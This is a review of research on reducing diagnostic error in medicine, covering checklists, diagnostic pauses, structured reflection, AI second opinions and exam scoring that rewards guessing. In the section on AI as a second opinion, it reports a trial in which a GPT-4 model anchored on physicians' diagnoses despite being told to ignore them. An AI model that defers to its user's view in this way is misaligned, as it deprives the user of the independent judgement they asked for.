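The checklist led doctors to consider more diagnoses, an average of 6.5 per patient compared with 3.4 in the other group. Doctors in the checklist group had already named 4.3 before they read it, perhaps because they knew it was coming and thought harder. But only one doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one after reading it. That doctor had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, but the checklist included medication as a cause. The patient stopped taking two drugs, and the swelling went away. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and only one patient had an extra test.

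One correction among 53 patients is about 2%, so most of the gap of 6.6 percentage points probably came from chance or from the extra thought that doctors gave before reading. Ely could not reach ten patients and assumed that their diagnoses were right. Eight of them were in the usual-care group, so this may have hidden some of that group's errors. But he also knew each patient's group when he recorded the final diagnosis, which may have biased the results in the other direction.

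The result looks better for emergency doctors alone, with error rates of 19.1% with the lists and 45.0% without (p = 0.04), but this compares only three doctors with two. The published average and spread imply that the two without lists were wrong about 40% and 50% of the time, more often than any of the other three. If the lists did nothing and these two were simply the most error-prone, chance would have put both in the usual-care group one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two doctors from five. The investigators also chose this comparison after the trial. At least three of the emergency "errors" may have been a matter of wording, because some doctors recorded only "abdominal pain", possibly for legal reasons, even when they had prescribed treatment for a specific cause.

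An adequate trial would have needed 230 patients in each group. The investigators assumed that the lists would halve the error rate, from 20% to 10%, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting this. For unrelated patients, the standard formula gives the number per group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

The first bracket reflects the risks the researchers accept of finding an effect that isn't there or missing one that is, and the second reflects the random variation in the number of errors. Patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. With ten patients per doctor and the similarity found in this trial, the number of patients per group must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.019, or 1.17, which brings it to 230. Halving the error rate is an ambitious target, however, and detecting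 a fall from 20% to 15% would take more than 1,000 patients per group by the same method.

### When the right disease is missing from the list

No list can include every disease. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when a list omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients, all short of breath and played by the same actor on video. For each patient, students could order any of 30 tests, look at the results and stop whenever they liked.

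One group of students gave only a final diagnosis. Another had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third group did the same but also received an alphabetical list of 17 causes of breathlessness, which included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients. Kämmer and colleagues warned this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (10 to 100) | Tests ordered | Minutes per case |
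|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list or prompt | 0.49 | 59 | 24 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 0.53 | 65 | 22 | 3:28 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 0.43 | 68 | 23 | 4:20 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 73 | 23 | 3:52 |

Only the list that included the right diagnosis improved accuracy significantly. The prompt had little effect, and the drop to 0.43 with an incomplete list could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the difficulty of the case and whether the answer was right, Kämmer and colleagues found that confidence rose by about ten points with either list, so students who read a list without the right disease became more confident without becoming more accurate.

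This result is worrying in a remedy for premature closure because confident doctors tend to order fewer tests, but these students ordered about as many as the others. Their tests were just as relevant, and they spent longer on each case. The complete list therefore seems to have helped by letting students recognise the answer among the 17 options, rather than by making them investigate further. It didn't make them consider more diagnoses either, since they wrote down 3.4 on average, compared with 3.7 for students who had only the prompt.

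Of the students given only the prompt, 69% wrote the right diagnosis in their notes at some point, but only 53% chose it in the end. So in about a third of their errors, they had thought of the right disease but chose another. They may not have known which findings distinguish the two diseases, and a list of names can't teach them that.

Kämmer and colleagues worry that incomplete lists could do harm. Their figures suggest that this would matter only if the lists were very incomplete. If c is the share of patients whose disease is on the list, students with a list do as well as students with nothing when

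0.75c + 0.43(1 − c) = 0.49, which gives c ≈ 0.19

A list would therefore help on average if it covered more than about a fifth of patients, and Ely aimed for 99%. Patients with rare diseases, whom doctors are already most likely to misdiagnose, might still do slightly worse.

Ely's lists did not have the large effect that this arithmetic predicts, most likely because his Iowa doctors had less to gain. The students got half of their cases wrong without help, while the doctors were wrong about one time in six and had usually thought of the right disease before they looked at the list. *Diagnostic Errors*, a 2022 study of trainee oral surgeons, also found no significant difference between those who used diagnosis lists and those who didn't (p = 0.56).

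### Why checklists work better in surgery

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 diagnostic checklists. Fourteen studies had tested whether a checklist improved diagnosis. Seven found that it did, six found that it didn't, and one had mixed results.

The less rigorous studies were more often positive. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported an improvement, compared with two of the six randomised trials. In a before-and-after study, participants typically diagnose a case, read the checklist and try again. Without a comparison group that also tries again, researchers can't tell whether any improvement came from the checklist or from the second attempt. One positive study used the records of real patients to test a checklist for abdominal pain. Accuracy was about 95% with the checklist and 82% to 86% without it, but the patients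 were not randomised.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues also found that checklists with concrete tasks, such as measuring the intervals on an electrocardiogram, improved diagnosis in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking, including lists of possible diagnoses. Some checklists count in both categories, and with so few studies the difference could be chance. Four of the five successes with tasks came from one research group, and three of those four used the same checklist for reading electrocardiograms. In the fifth, readers found 50.1% of the abnormalities on X-rays with a checklist, compared with 41.9% without it.

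Checklists may work better for concrete tasks than for diagnosis because the errors are different. AHRQ distinguishes errors of execution from errors of planning. A surgeon who marks the wrong leg, or a nurse who forgets to wash her hands before inserting a tube, had the right plan and failed to carry it out. A checklist prevents this by making sure nobody skips a step. A doctor who diagnoses the wrong disease has usually completed every step and reached the wrong conclusion, often for lack of knowledge. Given an item such as "What else can it be?", the doctor has to find a mistake without any hint of where it is.

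A differential-diagnosis checklist can help with one kind of diagnostic error, in which the doctor knows the disease well but doesn't think of it. This would explain why Kämmer's students did better when the list named the right disease than when the instructions only told them to think of alternatives. According to AHRQ, general reminders to slow down, such as the SLOW mnemonic, have mostly failed to improve accuracy.

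Ely and colleagues had foreseen other difficulties, and wrote that checklists for diagnosis might be a "bridge too far". Surgical teams read their checklists aloud at a fixed moment, before the first incision, and everyone can see whether someone has done each task. Doctors usually diagnose alone and in silence, sometimes over months, with no obvious moment to stop and read a list. Nobody else can tell whether a doctor who ticks off "pulmonary embolism" has seriously considered it.

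In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013), which AHRQ describes, diagnosis lists improved medical students' accuracy in hard cases but lowered it in easy ones. The students in Kämmer's study benefited in both. If lists help only in hard cases, doctors would have to recognize those cases to know when to use a list, but the internists in the *JAMA Internal Medicine* experiment were almost as confident in the hard cases as in the easy ones.

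Using lists for every patient takes time and may lead to unnecessary tests. AHRQ notes that most studies ignore these drawbacks. Fifteen emergency physicians at two US academic hospitals tried Ely's lists and a general checklist for two months. In 348 uses, they changed their working diagnosis 37 times and planned an extra test 77 times, but nobody checked whether the new diagnoses were right. At one of the hospitals, scans and X-rays for patients with chest or abdominal pain rose from 1.05 to 1.40 per patient. Some of the extra imaging may have been useful, but doctors already overestimate the probability of many diseases, and a list of thirty more diseases gives them new reasons to test.

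### Lists written by computers

A printed card lists the same diagnoses for every patient with a given symptom, but a computer program can suggest diagnoses that fit the patient's age, history and findings, which should make the list shorter and more relevant.

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 Japanese physicians 16 written cases. An AI system had taken the histories from real patients and produced ten possible diagnoses for each. Half of the physicians saw the history and the ten diagnoses, and half saw only the history. Each physician had two minutes per case and could give up to three answers. Physicians with the list had the right diagnosis among their answers in 57.4% of cases, and those without it in 56.3%.

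This near-tie may combine two opposite effects. Harada and colleagues chose eight cases in which the computer's list contained the right diagnosis and eight in which it didn't. In the first eight, physicians with the list were right 84% of the time and those without it about 73%. In the other eight, the figures were 31% and 39%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both go in the same direction as in Kämmer's experiment. If the differences are real, a computer whose list included the right diagnosis nine times out of ten would raise accuracy by about nine percentage points.

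In 15% of cases, physicians who had the list gave only wrong diagnoses, all of which the computer had suggested. This happened in 25% of the interns' cases and 9% of the senior physicians'. The least experienced doctors, who have the most to gain from a list, also seem the least able to reject its mistakes.

The largest trial with real patients tested Isabel Pro, a commercial program that suggests diagnoses, in four Swiss emergency departments (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*). According to the trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, each department alternated between periods with and without the program, for six periods in all. The patients had fever, abdominal pain, fainting or vague complaints. During the periods with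 the program, the researchers asked doctors to consult it at least once per patient.

Swissinfo reports that among about 1,200 patients, 18% had signs of a poor diagnosis whether or not their doctors had the program. These signs included a change of diagnosis, an unplanned return to medical care, an unexpected move to more intensive care within a day of admission, and death. Patients can return or die even when the diagnosis was right, so this measure would understate any fall in errors. The margin of error is at least four percentage points either way. The result makes it unlikely that the program halved the problems, but the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the one correction in 53 patients that Ely saw. The title of the University of Bern's announcement, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* (2025), is much broader than the result supports.

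Newer AI systems would probably leave the right disease off their lists less often than the programs in the earlier trials. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported in *Science* in April 2026 that a language model outperformed physicians in all of their experiments on diagnostic reasoning, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. One experiment compared second opinions from the model and from human experts on randomly selected emergency patients. But the doctor still has to choose from the list, and Harada's physicians left out the right diagnosis in 16% of the cases in which the computer had named it.

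## Do pauses and second looks prevent errors?

In experiments, reconsidering a diagnosis prevents some errors, but the average benefit is small. Pilot studies of planned pauses with real patients recorded what doctors did differently but could not show whether errors fell. A second look helps more when it adds information the doctor lacked the first time, such as a test result or a colleague's knowledge.

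### What a diagnostic time-out asks

Diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor or team stops to question the working diagnosis, borrow their name from surgery. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization, which works with US children's hospitals, has a template for teams with questions along these lines:

1. Does anything about the patient need an answer now?
2. Have biases or other influences affected the team's judgement?
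3. Which findings does the diagnosis fail to explain?
4. Could a problem in another organ cause the same symptoms?
5. Are there warning signs or new symptoms, or could this be an unusual form of a common disease?
6. Has the team ruled out the worst possibility, including diseases that doctors often miss?

*Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends a technique called prospective hindsight, in which the doctor imagines a future where the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

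For the man with suspected vasculitis, the third question would have drawn attention to the lesions that kept growing while he felt better. But somebody has to call the time-out, and by then his doctors no longer regarded the diagnosis as provisional. Many of the suggested triggers depend on a doctor's doubts. The children's template lists a gut feeling and uncertainty about a dangerous disease, though it also lists triggers that don't require doubt, such as a parent's worry and any illness the ward rarely treats. Ely and Graber also suggest a time-out when a patient arrives with a diagnosis that may be wrong.

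A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early feels no doubt, so a trigger that doesn't depend on doubt should catch more of these errors. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a review of chest diseases, proposes a time-out whenever a treatment doesn't work as expected. If a patient with supposed asthma hasn't improved after about four weeks of anti-inflammatory treatment, the doctor should ask whether it is asthma before adding another drug. A similar rule for scans would have made the vasculitis team pause within weeks.

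### Pauses in clinics and hospitals

In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018), Huang, Kriegel and colleagues tested automatic prompts for diagnostic pauses. Clinicians at an academic primary care practice received a prompt when they saw an urgent-care patient who had made another urgent visit in the previous two weeks. Nine physicians took part in the first phase, and 16 physicians and two nurse practitioners took part in the second. They answered 82 of 135 prompts (61%), and by their own account, 13% of the prompts led to a new action.

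Six months later, the researchers checked the patients' charts and found that the diagnosis differed from the initial working diagnosis in 13% of cases. The study didn't compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors had received no prompt, so we can't tell from this figure whether the pauses prevented errors. The 13% may also include cases in which a doctor used the pause to correct the working diagnosis, so it isn't a pure error rate.

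When a doctor acts differently after a pause, that is weak evidence that the pause helped. The doctor may order a blood test that reveals the right disease, finds nothing, or gives a false positive that leads to a wrong diagnosis. Ordering the test would count as a changed action in all three cases.

The same problem affects a year-long pilot of time-outs by eight clinicians who care for children in hospital. They took new actions in every case. More than half of the time-outs failed to support the first diagnosis, and the clinicians then investigated other diagnoses. But they mostly chose the cases by intuition, so they probably paused over patients whose diagnoses they already doubted. They had no comparison group to show how often they would have done the same without a time-out.

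Researchers at the University of Michigan offered hospital physicians a checklist to prompt a pause, along with privacy screens, noise-cancelling headphones, a breathing exercise and an app that suggested further diagnoses. They compared 75 patients from before the change with 85 from after it. The physicians used the checklist in 17 of 44 shifts and the app in three. Their average confidence went from 7.7 to 7.8 out of 10, and the average number of diagnoses they listed per patient went from 1.8 to 2.0. The clearest change was in laboratory tests, which rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per patient. The researchers could not measure errors, so they could not tell whether the extra tests were useful or wasteful. In interviews, some physicians said that the checklist came too late in their work or covered things every medical student knows.

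Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, had senior residents reassess any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. The residents ruled out the leading diagnosis in 3 of 7 patients when they had the reassessment tool and in 13 of 25 when they didn't. One different result in the group of seven would have changed its rate by 14 percentage points, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the tool works.

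### Does slowing down help?

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 117 residents spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they diagnosed correctly and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. The experiment compared each resident's correct answers with the same resident's wrong ones, so the gap doesn't just mean that better doctors work faster. Many proposals for pauses assume instead that doctors who take longer make fewer mistakes.

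However, Staal and colleagues didn't tell the residents to speed up or slow down. They randomized only which cases the residents read beforehand, trying to mislead them with a disease they had just seen, but this failed. They acknowledge that residents may have solved the easier cases both quickly and correctly. Someone taking an exam may likewise spend longest on the questions they get wrong, but rushing wouldn't improve their answers.

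In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues compared physicians with one another and found the opposite pattern. Physicians who took longer over their first diagnoses were more accurate, although time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

In a 2014 experiment described by Mamede and colleagues, Norman and colleagues tested whether slowing down helps doctors. They told some physicians to be as quick as possible and others to be careful and reflective, and found no difference in accuracy. Extra time alone therefore seems to do little for doctors who have no particular task to do with it.

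### Listing the evidence for and against

In structured reflection, a method that Mamede developed with her colleagues, the doctor writes down a first diagnosis, returns to the case, and lists the findings that support it and those that contradict it. The doctor then names other possible diagnoses, makes the same two lists for each, ranks all the diagnoses, and chooses one.

For the man with suspected vasculitis, the biopsy would be listed as evidence for vasculitis, and the growing lesions as evidence against it and for a tumour. The relief from steroids would be listed as evidence for both diseases, making it obvious that it barely distinguishes them.

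In earlier experiments with complex cases, structured reflection raised accuracy by 40% or more. It also counteracted mistakes that researchers had induced by first showing doctors a similar-looking disease. The second result comes close to testing whether premature closure causes errors or is only a name for them. The doctors had the same misleading experience and the same findings, but they made fewer mistakes when they had to keep thinking, so at least some of the errors seem to depend on stopping too soon.

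But the method took five to seven minutes per case, which Mamede and colleagues consider too long for ordinary practice. In *Think Twice*, they tested shorter versions on 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. The physicians first diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They then returned to each case under one of four sets of instructions and gave a final diagnosis. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

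| Task on returning to the case | First score | Final score | Extra time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a final diagnosis only | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings for the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List findings for and against it | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 |

Scores rose significantly overall, but the gains did not differ significantly between the four groups. There is no sign that looking for contrary evidence, the usual advice against confirmation bias, worked better than looking for support. The overall gain of 0.04 is about one more correct diagnosis in every 25 difficult cases, for about 45 minutes of extra work. Mamede and colleagues suggest that gains were larger in the earlier experiments because doctors had to name alternatives and examine the evidence for each.

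### When reconsidering makes things worse

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) found that naming alternatives did not improve the diagnostic accuracy of students in Ireland. The researchers gave 186 students four written cases. A control group wrote down only a first impression, while the others went through structured reflection and had to name either two or six alternatives. Those asked for six named only three on average.

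Students who gave a first impression were right in 47% of cases. Those who reflected were right in 42% of cases if asked for two alternatives and 41% if asked for six. These differences could be due to chance. The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis 83% of the time. They changed 70 diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

Students who reflected had the right disease somewhere among their answers about 70% of the time. Like Kämmer's students, many had thought of it and then preferred another diagnosis. According to Mamede and colleagues, reflection helps only people who know enough to recognise which findings matter, so students may gain less than doctors. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly, in which case their "first impressions" may have involved much reflection.

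Doctors had much better results in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, a Canadian and Scottish experiment by Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013). Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and six residents in the same specialty each diagnosed ten cases. They first saw only the main complaint and some background, such as the patient's age, and committed to a diagnosis. They then received the rest of the information with instructions for analysing it.

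The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Participants changed about a third of their diagnoses, and 96% of the changes replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one. Bass and colleagues attribute the improvement to the analysis, but the participants had also learned much more about each patient. No group received the new information without the instructions, so the information may account for most of the improvement. The experiment does show that experienced specialists who learn something new can abandon a diagnosis they have committed to.

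### The SLOW questions

A reminder that takes a few seconds would be more practical than several minutes of writing. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) introduces four prompts whose initials spell SLOW. Doctors ask themselves whether they are sure, what is lacking and how the findings link together, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst-case scenario is. Each prompt targets known biases, and "Opposite", for example, is meant to counter anchoring.

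In an online trial, doctors and a few students answered ten cases written to trigger biases, and half of them had to work through the SLOW questions after each case. The SLOW group got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group (p = 0.49). O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped the questions would help participants get about one more case right out of the ten. The margin of error makes a benefit of more than half a case unlikely. However, about three-quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

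The prompts didn't slow people down much. Participants who used them took about 25 minutes in total and the others about 23, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants just clicked through the questions. One case required participants to account for how rare a disease was when calculating its probability, which asking "Am I sure?" doesn't teach anyone to do. Nobody with the prompts got it right, and only one person without them did.

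Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. O'Sullivan and Schofield thought the interviewees' plans for patients became safer, even when their diagnoses didn't improve. A doctor who still suspects the wrong disease but arranges an early follow-up has reduced the danger, and a trial that counts only correct diagnoses wouldn't measure this.

### How large is the average benefit?

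In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), Staal, Hooftman and colleagues combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants in total, on tools meant to improve a doctor's or student's thinking during diagnosis. The results varied widely until the researchers removed three studies that had trained participants with the tool beforehand. The average effect in the remaining studies was a Hedges' g of 0.20, with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.29.

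Hedges' g expresses a difference between two groups in terms of how much individual scores vary:

g ≈ (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation

The calculation of g also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.20 means that the average person with a tool does better than about 58% of people without one, compared with 50% if the tools made no difference.

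In Lambe's control group, average accuracy was 47%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations would add 0.20 × 26, or about five points, and raise accuracy to 52%. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from about three to eight points.

Even five points may be an overestimate. Lambe's students had only four cases each, so luck had a large effect on their scores. With 16 cases each, luck would partly even out, and the standard deviation might fall to about 13 points. The same g would then correspond to fewer than three extra correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

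Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important and say hospitals could use such tools routinely. A few more correct diagnoses per 100 would matter in a large hospital if they came at little expense. But the estimate comes from experiments rather than ordinary care, and the researchers couldn't identify any type of tool that worked better or any type of participant who benefited more. They also want larger studies in clinical practice.

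### A colleague's opinion

A second doctor may know something the first doesn't. Emergency patients seldom benefit from this because their stay is short and often only one doctor manages their care, as Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) point out in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*. Other hospital patients have ward rounds, staff meetings and changes of shift, at which someone else may question the diagnosis.

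*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (Freund et al., 2018) reports a trial in which French emergency physicians were to discuss their patients with a colleague three times a day. One doctor briefly presented each case and the other gave feedback. Six departments each worked this way for one ten-day period and as usual for another. Reviewers who didn't know which patients had been cross-checked examined 1,680 cases for adverse events, which included near misses as well as serious harm.

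In a trial of cross-checking between emergency physicians, adverse events occurred in 54 of 840 patients with cross-checking (6.4%) and 90 of 840 without it (10.7%), or about one fewer for every 24 patients. Most of the reduction was in near misses. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but the margin of error ran from a 57% fall to an 18% rise. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, note that the trial was too small to show whether cross-checking reduces these serious events. They add that doctors in the usual-care periods sometimes consulted colleagues anyway, which would have made cross-checking look less effective than it is.

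This is better evidence than any of the time-out pilots, because the trial had a comparison group and measured what happened to real patients. But it covered medical errors in general, so some of the benefit may have come from catching a wrong dose or a forgotten test rather than a wrong diagnosis.

### AI as a first or second opinion

An AI system can give a second opinion when no colleague is free. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared two ways of using one. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that was instructed to act as a partner in diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers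 afterward. The AI also summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only ordinary sources. The AI alone averaged 87%. These are scores on a 19-point scale that also gave credit for plausible alternatives, supporting evidence and sensible next steps, so they are not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. The three-point gap between the AI-first and AI-second groups could be due to chance.

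The 75% came from the answers the second-opinion group gave before consulting the AI. Their improvement therefore combines the effects of the AI's advice and of looking again, and no group looked again without the AI. The advice probably accounts for most of the improvement, given the small gains in *Think Twice*. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the second-opinion cases and fell in 12.

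The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't, even though it was instructed to ignore them. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the doctor, and connect it with training on human preferences, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user. A doctor is therefore more likely to get an independent opinion by leaving their own diagnosis out of the request.

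A 2026 experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested AI help during consultations. After adjustment, physicians had the right disease among their top three diagnoses in about 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The uncertainty range for the difference is 3 to 23 percentage points. Help during the consultation has an advantage over a later review because the doctor can still ask the patient another question.

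### New evidence or the same evidence again

Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether a second look adds new evidence. Suppose vasculitis and a tumour are equally likely until a biopsy report triples the odds of vasculitis, making it 75% probable. Reading the report again should leave the probability at 75%. A doctor who treats the second reading as further support would triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, and feel 90% sure with no new evidence.

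Going back over the same findings can help only if the doctor missed or misjudged something the first time. Mamede and colleagues think reflection works by helping doctors catch these mistakes. They cite research in which reconsidering a diagnosis improved accuracy when doctors could return to the findings, but not when they had to rely on memory.

A doctor who pauses alone, answers the SLOW questions or rereads the notes still has only the original findings. A colleague or an AI system can add knowledge the doctor lacks, but neither can take account of a symptom the doctor left out of the summary. A new question, examination or test provides new evidence about the patient, but it is worthwhile only if the result could change what the doctor does. A repeat visit also provides some evidence, since a patient who returns within two weeks may not have recovered as expected.

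## What do single-answer exams reward?

An exam that gives a mark for each correct answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, rewards students for answering every question, even when they have no idea. Some medical schools have subtracted marks for wrong answers or asked students how sure they are. Both methods can reward students for admitting doubt, but the scores depend partly on how willing each student is to take risks. No study seems to have tested whether years of single-answer exams make doctors less tolerant of uncertainty with patients.

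### When a guess pays

Medical students spend years on questions with one correct answer in the key, so their exams are the closest human case to answer-forcing. If only correct answers count, a guess never loses, just as for a model scored only against an answer key. If a wrong answer loses λ marks and a blank scores 0, a student with probability p of being right can expect an answer to be worth

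p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the same formula as the treatment threshold, H / (B + H), where B is the one mark for a right answer and H is the penalty λ for a wrong one. It also applies to an AI model whose training subtracts reward for wrong answers.

| Marks lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
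| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

Exams with penalties usually use formula scoring, which deducts 1 / (k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer to a question with k options. With four options, a blind guesser gets on average one question right for every three wrong, and the three penalties of 1/3 cancel the mark gained. The threshold for answering is then 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, so a student who can rule out one option should answer.

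NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module from a US educational measurement body, describes a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option in each. A student who guesses among the remaining options will, on average, get five right and ten wrong. With a third of a mark deducted for each wrong answer, that is a gain of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 marks. Examiners used to tell students not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that students who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able students who followed it.

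Formula scoring discourages only blind guessing. A student who is 40% sure of a diagnosis still gains marks on average by naming it. If a correct answer earns one mark, an examiner who wanted students to answer only when they were at least 75% sure would have to subtract three marks for each wrong answer.

Examiners can also give marks for blanks instead of subtracting them for errors. A blank worth 0.2 marks produces the same 20% threshold as a penalty of 1/4. But *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* reports that the two rules are equivalent only for people who are indifferent to risk, and that students in a field experiment with real exams treated them differently.

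### The "don't know" option

Dutch medical students sit a progress test four times a year, and every year group takes it at the level expected of a new graduate. First-year students can't know most of the answers, so for many years the test let students choose a question mark, which scored zero, and deducted marks for wrong answers. *The progress test of medicine* (2016), an account of the Dutch test, explains that this was meant to teach students that they cannot know everything.

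The usual objection to a "don't know" option is that cautious students will choose it even when they know something about the question. Muijtjens (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, measured how much students knew about the questions they skipped. Medical students in Maastricht took true-false tests with a "don't know" option and then had to replace every "don't know" with an answer. They got about 55% of these right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Answering everything raised their scores by 2.5 percentage points in one test and 3.4 in the other, about a quarter of the typical spread between students. Students who chose "don't know" were therefore mostly right that they didn't know, but the most cautious ones lost some marks.

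Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, ran a randomised experiment with 337 Dutch radiology residents. Each resident answered 100 true-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-mark penalty for wrong answers, then 100 similar questions with neither. Residents chose "don't know" for a little over a quarter of the questions that offered it. After accounting for training and background, scores on the test without penalties explained 27% of the variation in scores on the test with penalties. The use of "don't know" explained another 8%, which Ravesloot and colleagues attribute largely to differences in caution. Some of that 8% may reflect differences in knowledge, since a single set of 100 questions measures knowledge imperfectly. Women chose "don't know" slightly more often than men but used it better, so neither sex had a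 net advantage.

Part of the case for the option is reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks the same people, with 1 as perfect consistency. Random guesses add luck to the scores, which should lower reliability. But Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017) found the reverse in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, which gave 298 students from four Dutch medical schools two 100-question tests, one with each kind of scoring.

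| | Reliability with "don't know" and a penalty | Reliability without them |
|---|---|---|
| Muijtjens, two tests | 0.72 and 0.74 | 0.66 and 0.66 |
| Ravesloot and colleagues, average of year groups | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, two tests | 0.73 and 0.77 | 0.80 and 0.82 |

It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the studies used different statistical methods and the students in the 2017 experiment were volunteers with nothing at stake. A test can also be more reliable without measuring knowledge better. If some students are consistently bolder than others, boldness will affect their scores on every test and make their rankings more consistent.

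In 2022 the Dutch schools dropped the question mark option and moved to a computer-adaptive test, which chooses harder or easier questions based on the student's previous answers. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students before and after the change.

Suppose an exam has 100 four-option questions and deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A bold student answers everything, gets 55 right and 45 wrong, and scores 55 − 45/3 = 40. A cautious student answers only 40 questions, gets them all right, and also scores 40. If both have to answer every question, the bold student still gets 55 right. The cautious student also gets 55 right on average if the other 60 answers are blind guesses, but more if they knew something about the questions they had skipped.

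The cautious students did better. Among first-year students with the same score on the old test, those who had left one standard deviation more questions unanswered scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new one. By the fifth year the difference had shrunk to 0.22, and it reversed within most subgroups of fifth-year students. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that some older students had learned to use the question mark tactically, in a way that hid gaps in their knowledge. The researchers had no information about the students' personalities or reasoning, so this remains a guess. The two tests also differed in other ways.

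Whether caution should count towards the score depends on what the exam is for. If the exam is meant to measure only knowledge, counting caution distorts the score. But Ravesloot and colleagues point out that doctors need to judge whether they know enough to make an informed guess, and an examiner could reasonably want to test that.

It is less clear that the option teaches this judgement. In an earlier study by Cecilio-Fernandes and others of progress tests, students became worse at judging what they knew as they advanced, and older students were more likely than first-years to guess and get the answer wrong. They may have been responding sensibly to the scoring, which made it worth guessing whenever their odds were better than chance.

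### Marks for certainty

Certainty-based marking requires an answer and a statement of how sure the student is. In 1995 Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, described a version he had developed at University College London. Students choose certainty level 1, 2 or 3 for each answer and receive that many marks if they are right. If they are wrong, they lose nothing at level 1, two marks at level 2 and six at level 3. The average marks are therefore

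Level 1: p
Level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
Level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Level 2 overtakes level 1 when p is above 67%, and level 3 overtakes level 2 above 80%.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
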